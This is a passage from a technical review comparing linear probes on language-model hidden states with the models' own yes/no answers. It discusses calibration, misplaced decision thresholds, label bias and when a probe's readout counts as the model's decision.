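Before 2025 most such comparisons used small models, and some researchers concluded from them that a model might be lying when its answer endorses a statement that a probe classifies as false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this idea in *Cognitive Dissonance* with two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual assertions by crowd workers (CREAK). The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in all six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-J, the probe's lead was less than 1 point on BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8%) and more than 20 points on CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

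They then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. Suppose that, in their example "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gives the wrong answer, Yes, a probability of 95%. If the probe favours No with only 55%, they call the disagreement confabulation, because the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. If the probe favours No with 95%, they call it deception, a term they keep from earlier work, though they say they take no view on the model's intentions. They use the term heterogeneity when the probe is better on some questions and the model's answer is better on others.

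Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration, meaning that statements scored at 70% are correct about 70% of the time. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its answers were reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ.

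Liu and colleagues also found that a weighted average of the probe's score and the answer's probability beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations. On SciQ, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. Tillman and Mossing saw no such gain, possibly because they took both scores from the same token in one pass, so each had less information to add to the other. Liu and colleagues' probe used a hidden state recorded after the candidate answer was added to the question, while the answer's probability depended on the states before it.

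The two models had no instruction tuning, and each experiment used a single prompt template, which limits what these results can show. On CREAK, where the probes had their largest lead, the models' answers were barely better than guessing. That lead partly reflects a prompt that did not work, and Liu and colleagues expected better prompts to change the result. For GPT-4o, calibration cannot fully explain the probes' lead on SimpleQA, because that lead was in AUROC, which stays the same when all the scores are shifted or stretched. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports a similar calibration finding for models that grade other models' answers. Linear probes trained on these graders gave better-calibrated confidence than the graders' own statements of how sure they were.

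Amini and Ciaramita, also in 2023, compared in-context probing with answers to prompts that contained worked examples. The models had to check climate claims, judge whether two medical questions mean the same thing, and detect hate speech in tweets. With the largest FLAN-T5 model (11 billion parameters), the probes did as well as the answers or better. With the smaller models, the answers were often close to random, while the probes were sometimes as good as the answers of much larger models. Rewording the instruction could reduce the answers on the climate task to near chance but affected the probes far less.

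They also trained the same kind of probe without an instruction. On climate claims and tweets, it needed no more examples than the instructed probe to match the model's own answers. On the medical questions, it needed 80 examples, while the instructed probe needed 40. The instruction may have mattered there because, without it, nothing in particular leads the model to compare two questions it processes in a row. The pattern fits Tillman and Mossing's finding that the main benefit of including a question is that the probe needs fewer labeled examples.

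### Answers that the model does not give

Other studies test whether probes can detect a model's mistakes from its hidden states. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in free text, then trained probes to predict which answers were correct. The probes worked best at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

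The probes were compared with two scores from the model's output. The first is the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when a further prompt asks whether its answer is correct. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models, with each method applied to the answer tokens.

| Model | Task | P(True) | Lowest logit | Probe |
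|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

These probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the lowest-logit score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that the models have several task-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

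In a further test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer or alternated between a right answer and a wrong one. They take this as evidence that a model can encode the correct answer and still generate a different one.

However, part of the signal comes from the question. With Mistral-7B, a probe on the last token of the trivia question, before the model had written any answer, reached 0.76, slightly above P(True). Orgad and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state at that token reflects its general ability to answer the question, which is also the concern about SimpleQA.

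Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, largely avoid this problem by comparing only answers to the same question. Their measure is

K = pairs in the right order / all pairs

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the order is right if the correct answer has the higher score. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score from its hidden states gives a higher K than any score from its output probabilities.

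One of the paper's questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The paper shows two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma-2-9B was much more likely to write "BMW" than either correct answer, and ranking the answers by the probability of writing them ordered three of the eight pairs correctly (K = 3/8). P(True) ordered five correctly, with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at the top. The probe ordered all eight correctly, but its highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

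The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than any of the output scores. The best output score was always P(True), and the probe beat it by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the correct answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The practical benefit was smaller, since choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and choosing the most probable answer already gave 22.3%.

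More recent results make the phrase "know more than they show" look too sweeping. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from given premises, and compared the probe with the yes-no margin as well as with the written answer. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 in AUROC for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. (The accuracy of the smaller model's answers was much worse than its margins would allow, mostly because of a misplaced cut-off.)

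They also tried the older design, in which the model writes its own conclusions and a probe predicts whether they are correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, these features reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone. Crude grading added to the problem, because labels based on keyword matching partly measure surface form. Orgad and colleagues graded most of their datasets with automatic rules, so surface features could also explain some of their probes' lead, although a wrong answer about a capital city need not look any different from a right one.

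The cut-off does not affect the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The two studies also test different abilities. Villuri and colleagues' models could work out the answers to synthetic logic problems from the prompt, while those of Gekhman and colleagues had to recall obscure facts. The margin quite possibly contains nearly all of the model's information about the answer in the logic problems but misses a good deal of it in the recall task.

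### What the labels contribute

Most of these comparisons are uneven, because the probe trains on labelled examples and the model's answer uses none. Liu and colleagues point this out, but the practice has continued. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), for instance, compares probes trained on about 100 examples per class with the unaided answers of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists the probe trained on labels as a ceiling for methods that use no labels, which describes its role better.

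| Comparison | Labels for the probe | Labels for the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tillman and Mossing | Up to several thousand | None; 1 to 32 in a separate test |
| Liu and colleagues | A training set for each dataset | None; fine-tuning in one check |
| Amini and Ciaramita | About 170 for the best results | About 3 worked examples for the best results |
| Orgad and colleagues | A training set for each dataset | None |
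| Gekhman and colleagues | Drawn from about 2,000 questions | None |
| Villuri and colleagues | 29 of 30 logical structures at a time | None; a fitted cut-off or four worked examples in separate tests |
| *How Do LLMs Persuade?* | About 100 per class | None |

Labels can help a probe find where the hidden states encode a property. They can also teach it how the experts defined harassment, which GPT-4o had to infer from the prompt. Learning that definition can improve the probe's results even if the model has no hidden knowledge. A probe may therefore do better because the model represented everything relevant but applied a different definition. Definitions are much less likely to differ on whether a SimpleQA answer is correct, so the probes' lead there needs another explanation, such as the difficulty of the questions or a real gap between what the model computes and what it reports.

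Fine-tuning the model so that it also learns from labeled examples can change whether its own answers or the probe's are more accurate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, and its answers then beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Amini and Ciaramita gave the probe and a fine-tuned model 200 examples each, and the probe scored higher in 13 of 15 cases across five model sizes and three tasks. The probe had about 10,000 trained weights, compared with 11 billion for the largest model. The number of labels is a likely reason the two studies differ, since 200 examples are very few for adjusting billions of weights.

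Worked examples in the prompt have had equally mixed effects. They did not help GPT-4o in Tillman and Mossing's tests. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) sorted free-text replies to a German survey into categories and found that worked examples raised the macro F1 of two open models by 0.18. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms within each category, then averages over the categories. A fine-tuned GPT model reached 0.87, which was 0.16 higher than the same model given worked examples instead.

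A fair comparison would therefore give the probe and the prompt the same labelled examples, including those used to choose the probe's layer or the prompt's wording, since either choice can fit the test if it is made using test data. Both methods should also receive the same text and be tested on the same unfamiliar groups. AUROC is suitable for both, but comparing accuracy requires a cut-off fitted in the same way for each. Villuri and colleagues add that any claim about hidden knowledge should be compared with baselines that include the margin and a version of it corrected for the model's general tendency to favour one answer.

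Comparisons should also give both methods equal computation, or at least report how much each uses. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* treats probes as needing much less computation than prompting, assuming the hidden states already exist. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes reusing these states as central to proposals for detecting misuse with little computation. Prompted probes do not save computation in this way.

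How strict the comparison should be depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a monitor can reasonably compare a probe trained on a thousand labels with a plain question, if those labels are available and their cost is counted. A claim that the model holds information it does not express needs a stricter baseline, which is the best output-based readout that can be built with the same labels. None of these comparisons fully meets that standard. Amini and Ciaramita come closest on labels, because they fine-tune on an equal label budget, and Villuri and colleagues come closest on the margin and its cut-off.

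## When the answer is wrong but the hidden states separate the cases

A probe can outperform a model's own answers for several reasons, and sometimes the same information is available without a probe. Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, is an extreme case. Villuri and colleagues asked it 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES every time. Its answers therefore did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, yet a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964. Most of the information missing from the answers was also available in the logits of the two answer words.

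### From a hidden state to one word

In a forced choice, greedy decoding picks Yes when the logit of Yes is larger than that of No, that is, when their difference, the margin m = u·h, is above zero. Converting the logits to probabilities does not change which is larger, and neither does dividing both by a temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. The answer therefore depends only on the sign of the margin.

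Information can be lost at two steps. Computing the margin m keeps only the part of h that lies along u, so adding any vector at right angles to u leaves m unchanged, even if that vector is what distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones. Taking the sign of m then discards its size, so margins of 0.1 and 9 both become Yes. Neither step can add information about validity, so validity can never be predicted better from the margin than from the hidden state, or better from the answer than from the margin.

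Villuri and colleagues distinguish three failures on this basis. One is a misplaced threshold. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 5.1, 4.6 and 4.2, and three invalid ones have margins of 4.4, 3.1 and 2.8. All six margins are positive, so the model always answers Yes and its accuracy is 50%. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs (the exception is 4.2 against 4.4), so the AUROC is 8/9. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.0 makes five of the six answers correct. The threshold offset is large here, because the mean margin of 4.03 is 4.9 standard deviations above zero (SD = 0.82).

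The layers may also compute a verdict that the output direction u does not capture. For example, let each hidden state have two numbers and let u = (1, 0). If the valid conclusions have the states (2, 3) and (1, 3), and the invalid ones have (2, −3) and (1, −3), the margins are 2 and 1 in both groups. AUROC is then 0.5 and no threshold on the margin helps, but a probe on the second number separates the groups perfectly.

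Or there may be no verdict to find. When Villuri and colleagues had the same model track an ant through a maze over four to six moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. (Strictly, this shows only that a linear probe found next to nothing.)

| Failure | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A different cut-off for the margin |
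| Verdict missed by the output direction | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states, or further training |
| No verdict | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that only rereads the same states |

The answers look the same under all three failures. The failures can also occur together, and the margin then ranks the cases fairly well, but less well than the probe does.

### One number for a small model

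The logic problems came from a corpus of 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas such as software testing, for a total of 600 sets of premises with a valid conclusion. For each set, Villuri and colleagues had a language model write an invalid conclusion that differed from the valid one by a single edit, usually a reversed statement. In a harder variant, the invalid conclusion rearranges the words of the valid one. For example, "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" becomes "the module builds successfully and CI marks the application as tested". They always tested the probe on a proof structure that was not in its training data, and they also checked how well the wording of the conclusion alone predicts validity.

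Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, all produced by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options made no difference. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, which flipped every correct answer, accuracy dropped to 38%.

The model's margins still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.887, but they were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues therefore fitted a cut-off on 29 of the 30 proof structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The margin alone can't give much higher accuracy. If the margins in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.887 allows about 80% accuracy at the best cut-off.

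Setting the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0%, without any labels. Burns and colleagues used this correction, which relies on the same assumption that half of the cases are positive.

With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 81.4%, about the same as with the fitted number. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins for the same problems with and without the examples. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, while AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The order of the problems changed somewhat (the rank correlation was 0.79), but nearly all of the improvement came from removing the offset. Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, which is higher than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably added computation.

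The larger models in the same family had little of this problem:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

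Free replies at 8B were weak because 113 of them contained no answer word, not because of the threshold. The remaining replies were right 93.7% of the time.

The hidden states hold some information about the verdict that the margin does not reflect. At 0.6B the probe's lead over the margin is 0.076, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.096. Part of this lead may arise because, at this size, Villuri and colleagues took the hidden state at the answer token, one position after the one that produces the margin. (The answer was always YES, so the token itself could not help the probe separate the cases.) At 4B and 8B they read both from the last prompt token, and the probe's lead was about 0.01, with intervals that barely exclude zero. The 4B model got 82 problems wrong in its free replies, and the probe classified 63.4% of those correctly. The hidden states of the larger models therefore still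 hold a little information that the answers lack, though far less than the smallest model's 50% accuracy would suggest.

### How far the offset explains the answers

One model that always answers YES could be an exception, so Villuri and colleagues tested 120 configurations, combining five small models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options. In 90 of these, the labels were words with a relevant meaning, and accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the mean margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero in either direction, accuracy was at chance, no matter how well the margins ranked the cases.

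Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If nearly all margins are on one side of zero, the answers hardly vary, and on a balanced set they can't be right much more than half the time. The result is still informative because the ranking of cases by margin stayed fairly stable while the answers changed. Within each model, the AUROC of the margin varied two to eight times less across configurations than accuracy did. Correcting the cut-off reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across configurations from 0.107 to 0.022.

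The offset depends on both the model and the prompt. A cut-off fitted on some proof structures worked on others, but one fitted with a particular phrasing reached only 63% to 75% accuracy on a phrasing whose offset was two standard deviations away. Anyone who changes the wording has to estimate the cut-off again.

Instruction tuning does not seem to cause the offset in these models. The base version of the 0.6B model, tested in a plain completion format, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES nearly every time, while the base version of the 4B model had almost no offset. These results come from one preprint that tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on synthetic problems in English. Since the effect nearly disappears at 4 billion parameters, it may not matter in much larger models.

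### Label bias

The threshold account mostly applies an old finding to a new question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured certain labels regardless of the text. The paper used prompts that contain a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked Positive or Negative, and attributed this to three biases: the model favoured the label that was most common among the examples, the label that came last, and words that are common in its training data. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative. Reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

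The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the output probabilities. For one prompt, the standard cut-off of 50% produced many false positives, while a cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. A badly calibrated prompt could therefore make a good classifier appear to perform no better than chance, and in 2021 this could be explained without examining hidden states.

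Zhao and colleagues corrected for the shift with the empty prompt described earlier, replacing the text with a meaningless string such as "N/A". This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The correction did little for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, where accuracy reached only 55.9% and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations across meaningless strings. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset there depends on real content in the prompt. The correction may also have worked better for Zhao and colleagues because their prompts contained worked examples, which caused much of the bias and were still present when the test text was "N/A".

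The offset also does not always favour Yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey statements and found that they leaned towards answering No in English, German and Polish, whether No meant agreement or disagreement. Laubrock had models judge whether German texts were written by people or by AI systems, and in 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

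### When the ranking is reversed

A new cut-off cannot repair margins that rank the cases badly. Psychologists keep the two problems apart with signal detection theory, which describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some level. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

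Here H is the share of positive cases that get a Yes, F is the share of negative cases that get a Yes, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the evidence separates the cases, and the criterion c measures how reluctant the observer is to answer Yes. AUROC corresponds to sensitivity and does not capture the criterion. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with the same AUROC can therefore need quite different repairs.

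When sensitivity falls below zero, the margin tends to rank the cases in the wrong order. This happened in the 30 configurations where Villuri and colleagues replaced the answer words with arbitrary letters, so that "B" meant that the conclusion follows and "A" that it does not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it separated the cases almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign would give 0.97, but knowing to do so requires labelled cases. Correcting the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%. Villuri and colleagues interpret this as a failure to connect the verdict to a symbol with no meaning of its own.

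Laubrock found a reversal even with the ordinary words True and False in place of letters, for the negated statements about cities. He calculated sensitivity (d′) from the AUROC of the margin, so the result does not depend on the cut-off. In all six base models, a probe at the last prompt token classified the statements perfectly. In two of them, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the margin also separated the statements perfectly. But OLMo 2 7B had a d′ of 0.80 (an AUROC of about 0.71), and Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of −0.88 (about 0.27). When the statement came before the question, Apertus dropped to −2.13 (about 0.07).

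These two base models also answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were misplaced. Moving the threshold would have helped OLMo 2 somewhat. It would have been close to useless for Apertus, because labelling more of the true statements "True" would have meant labelling even more false ones "True".

The margins may have followed a simpler property, namely whether the city and the country belong together. Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to score true negated statements below false ones, as expected if it had learned this property. Bokaro is not in China, so such a probe would score "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as false although it is true. Laubrock did not test whether the answers followed this probe statement by statement. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ was 3.36 for OLMo 2 and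 at the maximum for Apertus, so the output had begun to reflect a distinction that had been decodable from the start.

This result, from public data, is fairly clear evidence that the hidden states contain a verdict that the output direction misses. It also limits the claim that a few worked examples only move the threshold. On the German texts, where margins also often ranked the cases backwards, 16 labelled examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions with short chat messages, while two examples hardly helped.

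### A gap that does not close with size

The largest reported gap between probe and answer comes from questions about cause and effect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used CLADDER, a set of causal reasoning problems. They selected 80 items that contradict common sense, where a prompt might stipulate that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe at the last prompt token on different items, ones that agree with common sense, and applied it unchanged to the 80.

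Ding and Zhang tested nine instruction-tuned models, seven of them from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probe accuracy was at least 0.969 in every model and reached 1.000 in the largest. Answer accuracy was between 0.350 and 0.525 and varied little with size beyond the smallest model. In the logic study, the gap between probe and answer accuracy had nearly closed at 4 billion parameters, so a gap of about 0.5 at 72 billion looks like a different phenomenon. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the causal direction that the prompt supports but fail to express it in a Yes or No.

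The two accuracies may not measure the same thing. Each item has a second version with the cause and effect swapped, and the probe's label is the causal direction. Several of the probe accuracies are impossible with 80 cases. For example, 0.994 matches 159 out of 160, so the probe's score seems to cover both versions of each item. The answer accuracy covers only the 80 items, with Yes correct for 38 and No for 42. A probe could perhaps tell the two versions apart by how the question is worded, without working out the right answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction label is "partly confounded with question format" and say that their claim about the probe should rest on more controlled items.

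Ding and Zhang used Qwen2.5-14B and made up problems whose wording did not match their causal structure. When they removed every causal verb from 20 problems in which a does cause b, the probe still accepted all 20. It accepted none of the 20 problems in which they added the words "a causes b" despite contradictory evidence. On an older template, though, it accepted every case in which a and b merely share a common cause. Ding and Zhang attribute this to an ambiguity in that template. They wrote six new families of 24 problems each to separate direct causes from common causes, correlations and misleading wording, and the probe was right on every problem.

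But Qwen2.5-14B's answers were also all correct. It answered Yes to every problem with a direct cause and No to every other in all six families, so the most carefully controlled items show no gap between the answers and the probe. These items show that a probe can follow causal structure in this model, but not that the probe on the original 80 items did so. Ding and Zhang do report that the answers fell to about 0.5 in the smaller test with 20 problems per condition. The probe also had trouble with problems unlike its training data. When two of the six families were left out of training, it was right on only 8.3% of the problems in one of them, while the answers stayed at 100%.

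Another control used five rewordings of the original question, including a passive version and one in Chinese. Separate probes for each wording had accuracies of 0.963 to 1.000 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's answers had accuracies of 0.525 to 0.713. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another had an average accuracy of only 0.672. The gap between probe and answer accuracy therefore remained after rewording, but no single direction in the hidden states accounts for it.

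### What accuracy leaves open

*Causal Tongue-Tie* does not report the AUROC of the final margin, so one cannot tell whether the 80 items show a hidden verdict or another misplaced threshold. The paper does report how often each model answered Yes, and combining this with the accuracies gives the number of correct and incorrect Yes answers. These counts set limits on the AUROC. In a pair made up of one item whose correct answer is Yes and one whose correct answer is No, the items are certainly in the right order if the model answered both correctly, and certainly in the wrong order if it got both wrong. If it got only one right, they could be in either order.

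| Qwen2.5 model | Yes answers where Yes is correct (of 38) | Yes answers where No is correct (of 42) | Possible AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11 | 23 | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| 1.5B | 38 | 42 | 0 to 1 |
| 7B | 27 | 29 | 0.22 to 0.80 |
| 32B | 6 | 9 | 0.12 to 0.82 |
| 72B | 36 | 38 | 0.09 to 0.95 |

The 1.5B model answered Yes to everything, just as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic problems, so we can't tell from its answers how well its margins rank the items. The 72B model's answers are nearly as uninformative. If the margins had an AUROC of 0.95, a new cut-off would correct most of the errors and the probe would be almost unnecessary. If the AUROC were 0.5, the verdict would be decodable from the hidden states but missing from the output, as Ding and Zhang suggest. The counts rule out a mere threshold problem only for the 0.5B model, whose margins cannot rank the items well wherever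 the cut-off is. It gave more Yes answers where No was correct than where Yes was correct, which is consistent with answers based on common sense.

One could narrow the range by making the doubtful assumption that the margins in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The formula for d′ would then give 0.06 for the 7B model, or an AUROC of about 0.52, and a new cut-off would be no use. However, in a study of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions, though for the probability of a generated answer, not a yes-no margin.

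Several of the paper's other checks are also inconclusive. Ding and Zhang passed hidden states from intermediate layers straight to the output weights and got a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.500 to 0.583, but this result also depends on where zero falls. They also report that many wrong answers were confident, with almost all of the probability on one word, but a large offset has the same effect. Rescaling the margins by a temperature left the share of Yes answers unchanged because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

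A test with Qwen2.5-7B gives weak evidence in the other direction. Ding and Zhang applied Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a cut-off to the margins of labelled calibration items. The margin separated those items perfectly at a cut-off of about −6.15, which made the fitted slope enormous. They dismiss the fit as degenerate, which is reasonable if the goal is well-calibrated probabilities. But perfect separation about six units from zero is also what a misplaced threshold would produce, at least for those calibration items and that wording of the question.

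In the same test, prompts with examples of worked reasoning raised the share of Yes answers from 11% to 79% on the items that contradict common sense. Yes was always the correct answer on those items, so a general shift towards Yes could explain the increase without any improvement in the model's reasoning about causes.

Ding and Zhang state that their release includes the Yes and No probabilities for each item. Anyone can use these to calculate the AUROC of the margin on the original 80 items in a few minutes, although the 32B and 72B runs did not keep item-level records of which answers were correct.

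## What would make a readout a decision

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, although a probe on its hidden states could distinguish most valid conclusions from invalid ones. Whether the model made the right decisions but failed to report them depends on what counts as a decision.

A narrow definition of a decision is the easiest to test. A model has decided that a passage is violent if processing the passage put it in a state that represents the verdict, rather than one particular word, and that causes its answer. Given a peaceful passage, the model would have been in a different state and answered differently. A decision in this sense can be wrong and does not require consciousness.

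### Information, knowledge, belief and the next word

The weakest claim one can make about a hidden state is that it carries information about the passage. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when part of a language model represents a property of its input, and makes this weak claim precise with mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before one sees the hidden state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new passages can't be lower than H(Z | h), so an expected loss below H(Z) shows that the hidden state carries information about the property. If half of the passages are violent, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least about 0.7 bits of this information, whatever the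 model answers.

For a hidden state to represent the property, Harding also requires that the model use the information for its task and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition is controversial. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that a passage is violent only if the passage is violent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition. It is worth keeping for decisions, because a model that wrongly classifies a passage as violent has still made a decision about it.

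In studies of hidden knowledge, a model knows the correct answer only if it has a state that tracks the truth from item to item, whatever the model answers. A decision tracks the model's own answer, so it differs from knowledge on the items the model gets wrong.

A belief should also hold across more than one question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.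 Finally, the model should use the representation to produce its output, in the way one uses a belief.

They argue that accuracy alone is too weak a test of belief, because in a dataset of uncontroversial statements "true" picks out nearly the same sentences as "true and easy to verify online". In their earlier tests on common facts, adding negated sentences reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A decision requires less than a belief, since a model can decide that a passage is violent without having a representation of truth that also works for arithmetic.

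A readout may also detect only the "Yes" or "No" that the model is about to write next. In a direct reply to a yes-or-no question, that word is the final answer, so the two are hard to separate. In a longer reply they can differ, because a model may write "No" while considering an objection and still conclude with "Yes".

### What the labels test

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about violence and agrees with expert labels on 90 of them. A researcher can train a probe on the experts' labels, which tests knowledge, or on the model's answers, which tests how well the hidden states predict its behaviour. The two are easy to confuse because a probe that predicts the model's answers perfectly also agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so it looks like a good detector of violence. Only the 10 questions on which the model and the experts disagree can show whether a readout follows the model's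 answers or the experts' labels.

When a model is trying to answer correctly, a readout of its decisions has to match its answers, including the wrong ones. Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. trained their probes on whether answers were correct, so their results concern what the models know. If such a probe contradicts a model's answer, that isn't evidence that the model had decided on a different answer.

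Training a probe on the model's answers is not enough to make its readout a decision either. A linear probe on the final hidden state of the last prompt token can predict a forced choice perfectly by recovering the margin between the YES and NO logits, but this would show only that the probe had found the next word. Qwen3-0.6B never answered NO on the logic problems, so such a probe could not be trained on its answers to them.

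### From "the probe reads yes" to "the model has decided yes"

The inference needs four premises, and a fifth if the claim extends to the model's behaviour in general:

1. The signal exceeds what the text alone gives.
2. It tracks the verdict and not merely the next word.
3. It survives changes of the prompt and the answer labels.
4. It contributes to the answer.
5. It also governs behaviour when nobody asks the question.

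If a classifier that only counts words separates the passages as well as the probe does, the probe gives no reason to think the model made a decision. The comparison needs a stated baseline because the hidden states are a fixed function of the prompt, so they can't contain information about the passage that the text lacks. They can only make that information easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures how much better a probe does with the baseline and the hidden states together than with the baseline alone. If it does no better, the probe provides no evidence of a decision, though the model may still have made one that word counts also predict.

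Reversing the question can separate the verdict from the next word. If the prompt asks whether "Bob punches Joe" is free of violence, the correct answer becomes No. A readout that tracks the verdict will still classify the passage as violent, but one that tracks the next word will classify it as nonviolent, which would refute the second premise.

The third premise is that a fixed readout still works when the prompt is reworded. It fails if the probe stops working when the question becomes "Is there violence in this text?" or the requested answer changes from "Yes" to "affirmative". Such a failure counts against that particular probe, but another probe might find the same verdict in a different direction of the hidden states.

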